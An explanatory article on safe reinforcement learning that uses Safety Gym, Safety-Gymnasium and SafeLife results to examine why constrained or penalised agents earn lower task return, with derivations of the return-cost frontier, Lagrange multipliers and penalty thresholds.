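# Safety and reward trade-offs in safe reinforcement learning: when methods that improve crash avoidance lower task return

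## Return, cost and the hazard navigation tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a robot's sensor readings, and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward, which is high when the task is going well. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and learned to control complicated robots. Most of that training took place in simulators, where mistakes hurt nobody. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also avoid doing damage, either during training or after deployment.

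The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy. Formally, a policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a when the environment is in state s. In current systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in an episode is the return. The layout of the task and the agent's own choices vary between episodes, so a policy has no single return, and training aims at the highest average:

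$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, $\tau$ is an episode in which the agent follows $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such episodes.

### The constrained problem

The formula has no term for harm. If a delivery robot earns reward only for parcels, a policy that delivers one more parcel by driving through a flower bed has the higher return, and training will favour it. Safe reinforcement learning usually deals with this by adding a second signal, the cost, which counts unsafe events. Typically the cost is 1 for each step the robot spends in a dangerous area or in contact with an obstacle, and 0 for every other step. The agent should then earn as much as it can while its average cost per episode stays within a cost budget $d$:

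$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

The best safe policy is the one with the highest return among those that meet the condition. Constrained Markov decision processes are older than deep learning (Eitan Altman's book on them dates from 1999), and in 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed them as the standard framework for the field in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued in part that safety requirements, unlike ordinary reward, have a natural stopping point. Below a certain level of risk, further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer, and the budget marks that level.

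The constraint applies to average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. For example, a policy with zero cost in three episodes and a cost of 100 in a fourth meets a budget of 25. Ray and colleagues mention other forms, such as a cap on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, or a separate limit for every state, but most experiments use the average. Many formal definitions also discount later steps, multiplying the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some γ below 1. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, defines both sums this way but scores finished policies on undiscounted totals.

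### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on safety and return comes from one family of simulated tasks. OpenAI released the first version, Safety Gym, in 2019, along with the paper by Ray and colleagues. A robot earns reward for a task in a flat arena that contains things it should avoid. Of the suite's three robots, Point turns and drives in the plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls in each and must learn to walk before it can do anything else. The tasks are Goal (reach a marked area), Button (press the highlighted button among several) and Push (move a box into a marked area). Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has nothing to avoid, level 1 has some unsafe objects and level 2 has many, which gives 18 environments with costs and 9 without.

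The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route and has to learn to steer by its sensors. The main sensor resembles lidar, the laser ranging that many self-driving cars use. The *BaseTask* page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, the successor suite, describes 16 sectors around the robot, each with a number between 0 and 1 for the closeness of the nearest object in that direction. An object at 10% of the sensor's range gives 0.9, and an empty sector gives 0. Each kind of object has its own set of 16 numbers, so the robot can tell a hazard from a goal. It senses only the nearest hazard in each direction and has no map of the arena.

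The unsafe objects differ a good deal in what they do to the robot:

| Object | Effect on movement | What produces cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | None: a circle on the floor that the robot can drive across | Each step inside the circle |
| Vase | Slight: a light block that the robot can shove aside | Each step touching or moving it |
| Pillar | Blocks the way | Each step touching it |
| Gremlin | A small moving object that the robot can bump into | Each step in contact |
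| Wrong button | A small fixed obstacle | Pressing it |

By default, the total cost of any step is either 0 or 1, whatever its source, so a robot that touches two vases while standing in a hazard incurs a cost of 1. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the raw hazard cost grows as the robot nears the centre of the circle, but the default rule turns any positive amount into 1. Cost in these tasks is therefore closer to a measure of time spent in unsafe contact than to a count of accidents. A robot that clips 25 hazards for one step each has the same cost as one that stays in a single hazard for 25 steps. The word "crash", meaning a collision, fall or other failure event, fits experiments that count such events, which Safety Gym's cost mostly does not.

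Cost also covers only what the designer has chosen to penalize. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazards and one vase at level 1, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting the vase. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and all of them count toward cost.

An unsafe step in these tasks has almost no consequence apart from the cost signal, and this matters more for return than any other feature of the tasks. Hazards appear in all 18 environments with costs, and they have no physical presence. Rigid pillars carry a cost only in the three level 2 Push environments. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the robot does, and when the robot reaches a goal, a new one appears somewhere else. An agent trained on task reward alone, the unconstrained agent, therefore has no reason to go round a hazard on its way to a goal. In *CRAX*, by contrast,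 an episode with a walking robot ends when the robot falls. A fall takes away all the reward the robot could still have earned, so even an agent that ignores cost learns to stay upright.

Safety Gym supplies the costs, but the experimenter sets the budget. Ray and colleagues set it at $d = 25$, which allows an average of one unsafe step in forty, and most later work has kept that number, including the benchmarks of Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, and Tomilin and colleagues. Nothing in the tasks requires a budget of 25, and some researchers want a much lower one. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, aim for zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and argue that existing methods often either miss that target or become overly conservative.

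Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium because Safety Gym depended on a software interface to its physics engine that had received no updates since 2021. They kept Safety Gym's three robots and three tasks, and added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"), tasks for several agents at once and a library of 16 algorithms. They also made the robots' camera views more realistic, since Safety Gym had only rudimentary visual input. They retuned the Point and Car robots, which had tended to oscillate, so returns from the two suites are not strictly comparable. Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in continuous control.

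Two of the added tasks set reward against safety more directly than navigation does. In Velocity, the robot gets more reward for running faster but incurs a cost if it runs too fast. In Circle, the reward is highest along a circular track, part of which lies beyond a boundary that the robot must not cross. Both tasks are designed so that a robot must give up some reward to stay safe. This is less obvious in Goal, where the reward depends on reaching places and the hazards lie on only some of the routes.

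### What a detour costs

The reward rule for Goal makes it possible to work out where a loss would come from. At each step the robot receives

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})$$

where $D_{\text{last}}$ and $D_{\text{now}}$ are its distances to the goal before and after the step and β is a scale factor. It also gets a fixed bonus on arrival. Over a whole trip the distance terms cancel in pairs, and what remains is β times the total distance closed. A robot that swings wide around a hazard loses reward while it moves away from the goal and earns the same amount back on the other side. The trip pays the same by either route. The detour costs time, and time matters because the episode stops after 1,000 steps.

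As a hypothetical example, suppose each trip earns a total reward of 3. The straight route takes 100 steps, five of them inside hazards at a cost of 1 each, and the route around the hazards takes 125 steps. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent that always drives straight finishes 10 trips, for a return of 30 and a cost of 50. An agent that always goes around finishes 8, for a return of 24 and a cost of 0. With a cost budget of 25, the best plan is to drive straight five times, which uses 500 steps and the whole budget, and go around the hazards four times in the remaining 500 steps. These nine trips give a return of 27.

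These three pairs of numbers lie on the frontier, the highest return that any policy can achieve at each level of cost:

$$F(d) = \max_{\pi} \{\, J_r(\pi) : J_c(\pi) \le d \,\}$$

The frontier never falls as the budget grows, because a policy that satisfies a tight budget also satisfies a looser one. It goes flat once the budget reaches the cost of the highest-return policy, which is 50 in the example. The frontier also lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, because an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies gets the average of their returns at the average of their costs.

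The steepness of the frontier in a real task has to be measured. Tomilin and colleagues trained one constrained method on their tasks at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered return by much more than loosening it to 35 raised it, as one would expect if return rises with the budget and then levels off. These results come from a single algorithm, so the frontier could lie higher at every budget. They also plot the paths of two agents through an episode of their own version of Goal. The unconstrained agent goes straight through the hazards and reaches 33 goals, while the constrained agent goes around most of them and reaches 31. This is only one episode, but it shows that a large drop in unsafe steps can come with a small drop in return when the detours are short.

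### Three ways to make the agent safer

Researchers try to reduce cost on tasks like these in one of three ways. They can subtract a fixed penalty, called the penalty weight, from the reward for each unsafe step and then train as usual. They can constrain cost by choosing a budget $d$ and training a policy to meet it, often with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while cost is over the budget and falls when it is not. Or they can add a safety filter, also known as a shield, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces those that fail the check.

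OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, illustrates the difference between a penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a penalty, the designer fixes the fine before training starts. If trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. A filter would brake to avoid a collision, without using a fine.

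Return usually falls when one of these changes reduces crashes or cost. The constrained agents of Ray and colleagues had lower returns than the unconstrained ones, and many later experiments have had the same result. The reason is harder to establish, because a fall in return can have two parts. Suppose an agent trained to the budget of 25 in the invented example gets a return of 20, while the unconstrained agent got 30. Of the loss of 10, 3 is due to the budget, and even the best safe policy would lose that much. A better method could recover the other 7. Experiments normally report only the total loss, since nobody knows the frontier of a task like Doggo Push, and the unconstrained agent may itself fall short of the best return.

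Researchers disagree about the main reason safer agents get lower task return. Some think safe behaviour simply earns less, so a successful method will lower return. Others blame learning algorithms that fail to find the good safe policies, or filters that block harmless actions along with dangerous ones. Still others argue that task return is a poor measure because it leaves out the harm a crash does. An agent that drives more carefully can lose return and still be the one its owner would prefer, so they would add a suitable crash penalty to the reward.

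## The view that the best safe policy earns less

A constraint works by ruling policies out, and the ones it rules out may be those that earn the most. Write Π for the set of all policies and $\Pi_d$ for those whose average cost stays within the budget $d$. Every policy in $\Pi_d$ also belongs to Π, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_d} J_r(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_r(\pi)$$

A safety budget only rules out policies, so it can't raise the highest return available. The best safe policy matches the best policy overall if some highest-return policy meets the budget, and has a strictly lower return if all of them exceed it. This is true whatever learning algorithm is used. When every highest-return policy is unsafe, better training can't close the gap, and a method that succeeds in making the agent safe should be expected to lower its return.

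The Velocity tasks are the clearest case. Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid under speed limits of 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 metres per second. Under the highest limit, an agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that optimizes only reward) earned a reward of 5,376 at a cost of 1,153. Agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, met a cost budget of 25 and earned 2,443, 1,594 and 844 at the three limits. Better training might raise those rewards somewhat, but a humanoid limited to walking pace can't collect the reward for running.

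In other tasks, the budget does not rule out the policy that an unconstrained agent learns. In the easiest version of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot steps between hazards, the unconstrained agent's average cost was 15, already within the budget. The subset argument gives no reason to expect a loss of reward in such a task.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that listing the best policies and deleting the unsafe ones does not always find the best safe policy. In tasks with several rewards, a policy can be the best of the safe ones even though some unsafe policy matches or beats it on every reward. The best safe policy may therefore behave in a way that training on reward alone would never favour.

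### A short route and a long one

Hazard navigation falls between Velocity and Walker Pathway, and its loss depends on how long the detours are. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and return is the number of goals reached. A short route to each goal takes 10 steps, 4 of them in a hazard at a cost of 1 each. A long route takes 14 steps and avoids hazards.

An unconstrained agent always takes the short route and reaches 100 goals at a cost of 400. An agent that never enters a hazard reaches 1,000 / 14 = 71.4 goals. With a cost budget of 25, the agent can take an average of 25 / 4 = 6.25 short trips per episode, which use 62.5 steps. The other 937.5 steps allow 67.0 long trips, for a total of 73.2 goals.

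The exchange rate between cost and goals is easy to find here. A short trip spends 4 units of cost and saves 4 steps, so one unit of cost saves one step. A clean trip takes 14 steps, so one unit of cost buys 1/14 of a goal. The whole budget of 25 buys about 1.8 goals, and the frontier up to a cost of 400 is the straight line

$$F(d) = \frac{1000 + d}{14}$$

An agent that learns perfectly still loses 27% of its return under the budget of 25. The loss would be much smaller if the clean route took 11 steps (90.9 goals with no cost) and much larger if it took 20 (50 goals). This assumes that entering a hazard only adds to the cost signal. If it ended the episode, even an agent trained on reward alone would take the clean route.

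### Why the first units of cost buy the most

In that example, every unit of cost saves the same number of steps because all the hazards are alike. Suppose instead that the goals alternate between two kinds. The first kind has the same routes as before. The second has a wide hazard, and the route around it takes 22 steps, while the short route still takes 10, with 4 of them in the hazard. A unit of cost then saves three steps at a wide hazard but only one at a narrow hazard, so an agent with a small budget should use all of it at the wide ones.

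An agent that incurs no cost now reaches 55.6 goals. Each of the first 167 units of cost adds a sixth of a goal, so the agent reaches 83.3 goals by the time it crosses every wide hazard. After that, only the narrow hazards are left to cross, and each unit of cost adds a fourteenth of a goal until the agent reaches 100 goals at a cost of 400. The frontier is concave because no unit of cost adds more goals than the one before it.

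The frontier is concave in every task of this kind, provided that the agent may choose at random. The basic reason is the earlier coin-toss argument. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved a more general version for discounted sums. They describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and so is cost. For any two policies and any proportion μ, there is a third policy whose frequencies are exactly the weighted average of theirs, and it needs no coin at the start of the episode, because it randomises its actions along the way. If the two policies are the best ones at budgets $d_1$ and $d_2$, the third has the averaged return at the averaged cost, and therefore

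$$F(\mu d_1 + (1-\mu) d_2) \;\ge\; \mu F(d_1) + (1-\mu) F(d_2)$$

Without random choice this can fail. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, on spending an advertising budget across many customers, shows that in tasks of fixed length the best value is a concave curve made of straight segments, but becomes a staircase if policies must be deterministic. In the two-route example, an agent that must always take the same route reaches 71.4 goals at every budget below 400 and then jumps to 100. A little randomness is enough to remove the steps. By a classic theorem used in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a finite problem with a single constraint always has a best policy that is a random mixture of two deterministic ones. Here those are always taking the short route and always taking the long one.

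### The multiplier as the price of cost

Concavity also gives the Lagrange multiplier a meaning. Suppose training subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of cost. A short trip then earns $1 - 4\lambda$ in 10 steps and a long trip earns 1 in 14. Per step, the two are equal when

$$\frac{1 - 4\lambda}{10} = \frac{1}{14}, \qquad \text{that is, } \lambda = \frac{1}{14}$$

When λ is below 1/14, the agent does best by always taking the short route, and when it is above 1/14, by never taking it. At 1/14, every mixture of these two policies earns the same penalized return, including the mixture that uses the full budget of 25. The multiplier for the best safe policy is therefore 1/14, which is also the slope of the frontier.

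The two numbers agree for a general reason. Plot every policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical. For a given λ, let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $J_r - \lambda J_c$ that any policy reaches. Then every policy satisfies

$$J_r(\pi) \le g(\lambda) + \lambda J_c(\pi)$$

which puts all the points on or below a straight line of slope λ. Each choice of λ gives such a line, and so an upper limit on the frontier at the budget $d$. The best multiplier, λ*, is the one whose line comes down lowest at $d$. If the frontier had a dent at $d$, even the lowest line would pass above it and leave a gap. A concave frontier has no dents, so the line touches it, and where they touch they have the same slope:

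$$\frac{dF}{dd} = \lambda^*$$

Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero as long as some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. No policy can have a cost below zero, so their theorem doesn't cover the zero-cost targets that some researchers prefer. Where the frontier has a corner, as at a cost of 167 in the second example, any penalty weight between the slopes on either side works.

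Economists call such a quantity a shadow price, meaning the value of one more unit of a scarce resource to someone who already uses it as well as possible. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies the idea to a question-answering system with budgets for time and text, where each multiplier is the accuracy gained from one more unit of a budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) applies it to safety, where a high multiplier at the optimum means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost. In principle, a research team could use the multiplier at the end of training to tell how much reward the agent would lose per unit of cost reduction, but only if the trained agent is the best possible one at that multiplier.

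### The Safety Gym results

If this view is right, agents that meet a cost budget should earn less, and the loss should grow as hazards become harder to avoid. The benchmark experiments of Ray and colleagues are the best-known evidence for both predictions. They trained agents on all 18 Safety Gym environments with costs, and set a budget of 25 for the constrained methods. They ran each algorithm three times in each environment, from different random starting points. Each run lasted 10 million steps for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for Doggo.

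They compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimization, an older relative of PPO) ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier to these algorithms. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a version of TRPO that recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update.

Returns differ greatly in scale between environments, so Ray and colleagues divided each agent's return by that of unconstrained PPO before averaging. They also computed a violation score, which is the amount by which the agent's cost exceeded the budget of 25, divided by the same amount for PPO. A score of 0 means the agent met the budget, and 1 means it exceeded the budget by as much as PPO did.

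| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Return, level 1 | Return, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.127 | 1.061 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.354 | 0.126 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.509 | 0.153 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.946 | 0.621 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly met the cost budget but lost between two thirds and three quarters of PPO's return. CPO lost about a fifth of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues concluded that "costs and rewards trade off against each other meaningfully."

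PPO-Lagrangian kept 0.354 of PPO's return at level 1 and 0.126 at level 2, which also fits this view. The extra hazards at level 2 should make clean routes longer and rarer, and the fixed cost limit of 25 is a smaller share of the cost that an unconstrained agent accumulates there. But denser hazards might also make safe behaviour harder to learn, and the benchmark offers no way to separate that effect from a lower return for the best safe policy.

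*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) includes a similar comparison between tasks. Its main experiments set each task's cost budget according to difficulty, but a check ran four methods with a budget of 20 on every task. One of them, a PPO-Lagrangian agent with access to the true costs, earned 23.5 on the Goal task of Safety-Gymnasium but only 1.81 on Push and 2.62 on Button. No other method did much better on those two. If the frontier is responsible, then at a budget of 20, tightening the budget must reduce the best achievable return far more on Push and Button than on Goal. That is plausible for Button, where the arena is crowded and contains moving gremlins.

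Designers build these benchmarks so that reward and safety conflict. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents partly to confirm that Safety Gym was not trivially safe, and Tomilin and colleagues gave their tasks conflicting reward and cost signals. A trade-off in such tasks is good evidence that the designers created the conflict they intended, but much weaker evidence of a trade-off in other tasks, such as navigating a warehouse or a road, where the fastest route may also be a safe one.

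### Changing the budget

A comparison at one budget gives at most two points on a curve. The experiment by Tomilin and colleagues with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 is more informative, because concavity makes a definite prediction about three equally spaced budgets:

$$F(25) - F(15) \;\ge\; F(35) - F(25)$$

The PPO-Lagrangian agents adjusted to each budget on all tasks. Consistent with the inequality, they lost much more return at a budget of 15 than they gained at a budget of 35.

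The size of the difference is a little suspicious, however. In the example with wide and narrow hazards, the frontier is straight from 0 to 167, so moving ten units of cost in either direction from 25 changes the return by about 1.7 goals. For the loss at 15 to be clearly larger than the gain at 35, the frontier has to bend noticeably between them. The *CRAX* tasks range from a two-jointed arm reaching for a target to a humanoid walking under a low ceiling, and it would be odd if all their frontiers bent in that same narrow range. PPO-Lagrangian may train worse under tighter budgets, which would produce the same pattern in addition to any effect of the frontier's shape.

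Other budget sweeps show a less consistent pattern. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, includes a test with limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 on a cost tied to motor power. As expected, CPO earned less return and played less accurately under the two tight limits than under the two loose ones. CUP, another constrained method, played least accurately under the loosest limit. Accuracy at hitting the right keys is not quite the same as return, but a looser limit allows everything a tighter one does, so it can't force the hands to play worse. Both methods ended training above the tightest limit.

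*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reported even worse results. The study trained a Lagrangian method on FormulaOne, a simulated driving task, at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The tighter the budget, the more the agent exceeded it, and the study concluded that the method had no usable frontier in that range.

These results are only weak evidence against concavity, which is a theorem about the best policies, but they show how far a sweep of trained agents can stray from the curve. The *CRAX* agents trained for 500 million steps, normally with ten runs per setting. The piano agents trained for 5 million steps with three runs, and the driving agents for 1 million steps with one run. The *CRAX* sweep had by far the most training and is also the cleanest, as one would expect if long training brings agents closer to the frontier.

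### What a gap between trained agents measures

An agent that meets a budget of 25 and earns 40 shows that the frontier at 25 is at least 40, but the frontier could be higher. Apart from noise in the averages, every benchmark score lies on or below the frontier, and training can leave an agent well below it, for instance because the multiplier rises too early. The difference between a constrained and an unconstrained agent therefore overstates the return lost to safety if the constrained agent falls further short of the frontier, and understates it if the unconstrained agent does.

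Some published results show such errors. In the middle version of Point Push in *CRAX*, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 54.6 at a cost of 368, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 10.9 at a cost of 24.4. FOCOPS, a constrained method that limits how far each update can move the policy, earned 40.5 at a cost of 24.6. Because a policy earning 40.5 was available within the budget, at least 29.6 of the 43.7 that PPO-Lagrangian lost relative to PPO was not due to the budget.

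On the easiest version of Humanoid Height, the low-ceiling task, the cost budget explains none of the lost return. The unconstrained PPO agent earned 5,230 and the PPO-Lagrangian agent earned 2,793, even though the unconstrained agent's cost of 20.2 was within the budget and so met the benchmark's standard for safety.

Comparing trained agents can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a constraint raised return. In the middle version of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a return of 73.3 within the cost budget, while unconstrained PPO earned 30.0 at a cost of 97.3. By the subset argument, a constraint cannot raise the return of the best policy, so the best unconstrained policy must earn at least 73.3, and PPO reached less than half of what was possible.

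Returns vary just as widely among methods with almost no safety cost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Hopper, a one-legged robot, while a simulated adversary disturbed it. The paper's new method earned 3,267 with an average cost of 0.03. A safety filter earned 1,170 and an older constrained method 1,374, both with zero cost. Before the new method existed, the older scores could have been mistaken for the best return possible with near-perfect safety on that task.

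The Safety Gym averages need the same caution. PPO-Lagrangian kept 0.348 of PPO's return with Point, 0.373 with Car and 0.0 with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO taught Doggo to walk and earn reward, so a Doggo that safely reached one goal would score above 0.0. The zeros almost certainly come from training, and without them the overall average would be 0.36 instead of 0.24. Ray and colleagues warned that their hand-tuned settings did not show the best each type of algorithm could do.

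A rough calculation suggests that the budget doesn't explain all of the remaining loss. Suppose that PPO's Point agents behaved like the unconstrained agent in the two-route example, reaching 100 goals at a cost of 400. For the best safe agent to reach only 34.8 goals on a budget of 25, the clean route would have to take about 33 steps instead of 14, more than three times as long as the short route. That seems unlikely in an open arena where most of the hazards are circles on the floor. The clean route may be closer to that length in crowded level 2 layouts, since a robot that senses only the nearest hazard in each direction can't always find the shortest clean path.

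## The view that crashes should be priced in the reward

The comparisons so far score task return and safety cost separately. Some researchers think this separation is a mistake. They argue that a car that hits a pedestrian has done its job badly, so its reward should fall by an amount that matches how bad the collision was. Avoiding a collision then raises the car's reward, so there is no trade-off between reward and safety. On this view, if a careful agent earns less task return than a reckless one, the task return leaves out the harm of crashes.

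The idea goes back to the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the requirements that goals must meet for this to hold. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) apply the hypothesis to safety in *ROSARL*. They argue that designers should put their effort into a better reward, instead of using constrained methods, which need a reward, a cost and a new training objective.

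The simplest version uses a fixed penalty weight $w$, so that training maximizes

$$J_w(\pi) = J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi)$$

A higher weight may still lower the task return $J_r$, but on this view only $J_w$ matters.

### The tipping point

In the two-route example, the best policy switches entirely from the short route to the long one at a weight of 1/14, or about 0.0714. Raising the weight from 0.07 to 0.072 therefore reduces the best policy's cost from 400 to 0.

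No fixed weight therefore yields the mixed policy that is best under a budget of 25. Any weight below 1/14 gives sixteen times the permitted cost, and any weight above it leaves the budget unused. At exactly 1/14 all mixtures score equally, so nothing in training favors the best one.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains why a merged reward can't always replace a constraint. With a single reward signal, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. If the best policy under a constraint has to randomise, a merged reward can't single it out, even if the designer knows the optimal multiplier and uses it as the weight. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even on average, so a player has no reason to play at random too. Only an opponent who adapts provides that reason, and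 a multiplier that changes during training plays roughly the same role. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, for a class of problems that includes constrained ones, there is no equivalent reward that depends only on the state and action.

Someone who holds this view need not be very troubled by this. If an unsafe step does harm worth 0.05 goals, the owner does best when the robot always drives through, and if the harm is worth 0.1 goals, the owner does best when the robot never drives through. The mixed policy never beats both of these, whatever the harm is worth. The owner loses something only if they care about the number 25 for its own sake.

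In real tasks, the agent's behavior should also change less abruptly as the weight changes, because detours come in many lengths. In the earlier example with wide and narrow hazards, any weight between 1/14 and 1/6 makes the agent cross only the wide ones, at a cost of 167. With dozens of kinds of detour, the cost would change in dozens of smaller jumps, and a patient designer could find a weight that brings it near the budget.

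### How large a penalty rules out crashes

A designer who wants no crashes at all has no use for the mixed policy and only needs to know how large the penalty must be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works this out for a world where unsafe states are traps: an agent that enters one stays there and receives $-K$ at every step forever. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that an unsafe action leads to a trap within $H$ steps. At best, the unsafe action brings $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-K$ forever. A safe action guarantees at least $r_{\min}$ forever. With a discount factor γ, the safe action is always better if

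$$K > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty $K$ of 0.11 is enough when the trap is at most 10 steps away. If the trap can be 100 steps away, $K$ has to exceed 1.73, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues study tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and they allow for chance. Their threshold for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

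$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

$D$ is the longest expected time to finish, across all policies and starting states. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, and it is 1 when nothing is random. If each step earns between −1 and 0 and $D$ is 20, the penalty must be below −20 without randomness and below −40 if noise reduces $C$ to 0.5. A weak penalty fails in a noisy environment because a quick crash can lose less reward than a long and uncertain trip.

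They prove that with any harsher penalty, the best policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. They also state the converse, that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which seems too strong. Where the fastest route is also the safe one, no penalty is needed. In their four-state example, a milder penalty that left out $D$ was also enough at some noise levels.

A robot doesn't know $D$ or $C$, so their algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's own predictions of return and makes it harsher as those predictions spread out. They tested it on a version of Safety Gym's Point Goal in which touching a hazard ends the episode. Plain TRPO and two constrained methods with a budget of zero learned risky policies with high returns and frequent collisions. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often and earned lower returns, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute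 to the reward for moving towards the goal.

The return fell here as well, and this penalty probably doesn't price crashes. It is so large that no amount of task reward can make up for a crash, and the resulting agents were very risk-averse. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase and hitting a baby would need different penalties. They also acknowledge that their method covers only unsafe events that end the episode, so it doesn't cover the standard Safety Gym hazards, which a robot can drive across.

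### Three penalty sweeps in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a grid world for studying side effects, in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die around the agent. The agent earns reward for a task and should leave unrelated patterns alone. In *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, Wainwright (2020) gives the example of a household robot that fetches coffee. Its owner doesn't want it to step on the cat or rob a grocery store on the way, but nobody can list everything it must not do. Partnership on AI, the nonprofit behind SafeLife, trained agents with PPO and a penalty that subtracted reward whenever a cell changed from its starting state. It admitted that this was an easy but not a good way to measure side effects.

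Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes what happened when the penalty weight varied. In pattern creation, the agent fills marked squares with living cells while other patterns stand in its way. Some agents earned a moderately high reward and others had few side effects, but none managed both. The benchmark's score was

$$75 \times \text{reward} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{side effects}$$

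Under the benchmark's own scoring, an agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps gets zero, and every agent in the sweep scored below that.

Pattern removal was easier, and most agents scored well. Small weights had little effect. At a weight of about 0.35, performance collapsed, and at slightly higher weights side effects fell almost to zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. This resembles the tipping point between the two routes, except that the reward dropped before side effects improved, and at weights in between the agents did worse on both.

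An agent that really maximizes penalized return can't behave like that. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy at weight $w_1$ and $\pi_2$ the best at a higher weight $w_2$. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

$$J_r(\pi_1) - w_1 J_c(\pi_1) \ge J_r(\pi_2) - w_1 J_c(\pi_2)$$

$$J_r(\pi_2) - w_2 J_c(\pi_2) \ge J_r(\pi_1) - w_2 J_c(\pi_1)$$

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves

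$$(w_2 - w_1)\,\big(J_c(\pi_1) - J_c(\pi_2)\big) \ge 0$$

Cost therefore never rises with the weight, and by the second line return can fall only if cost falls too. Either the agents near 0.35 must have fallen short of the best policies for their weights, or the penalty didn't match the side effects that the benchmark measured. Both are plausible. The first could happen because an agent that loses reward for nearly everything it tries may stop trying before it finds a careful way to do the task.

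In the navigation task, the agent only has to reach an exit. The level has a green region, where walking past a pattern usually wrecks it, and a yellow region, where new random patterns soon cover any damage. A safe agent would go through the yellow region, but no penalty weight reliably taught the agents to do this. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but substantial side effects remained. Changing the discount factor made little difference.

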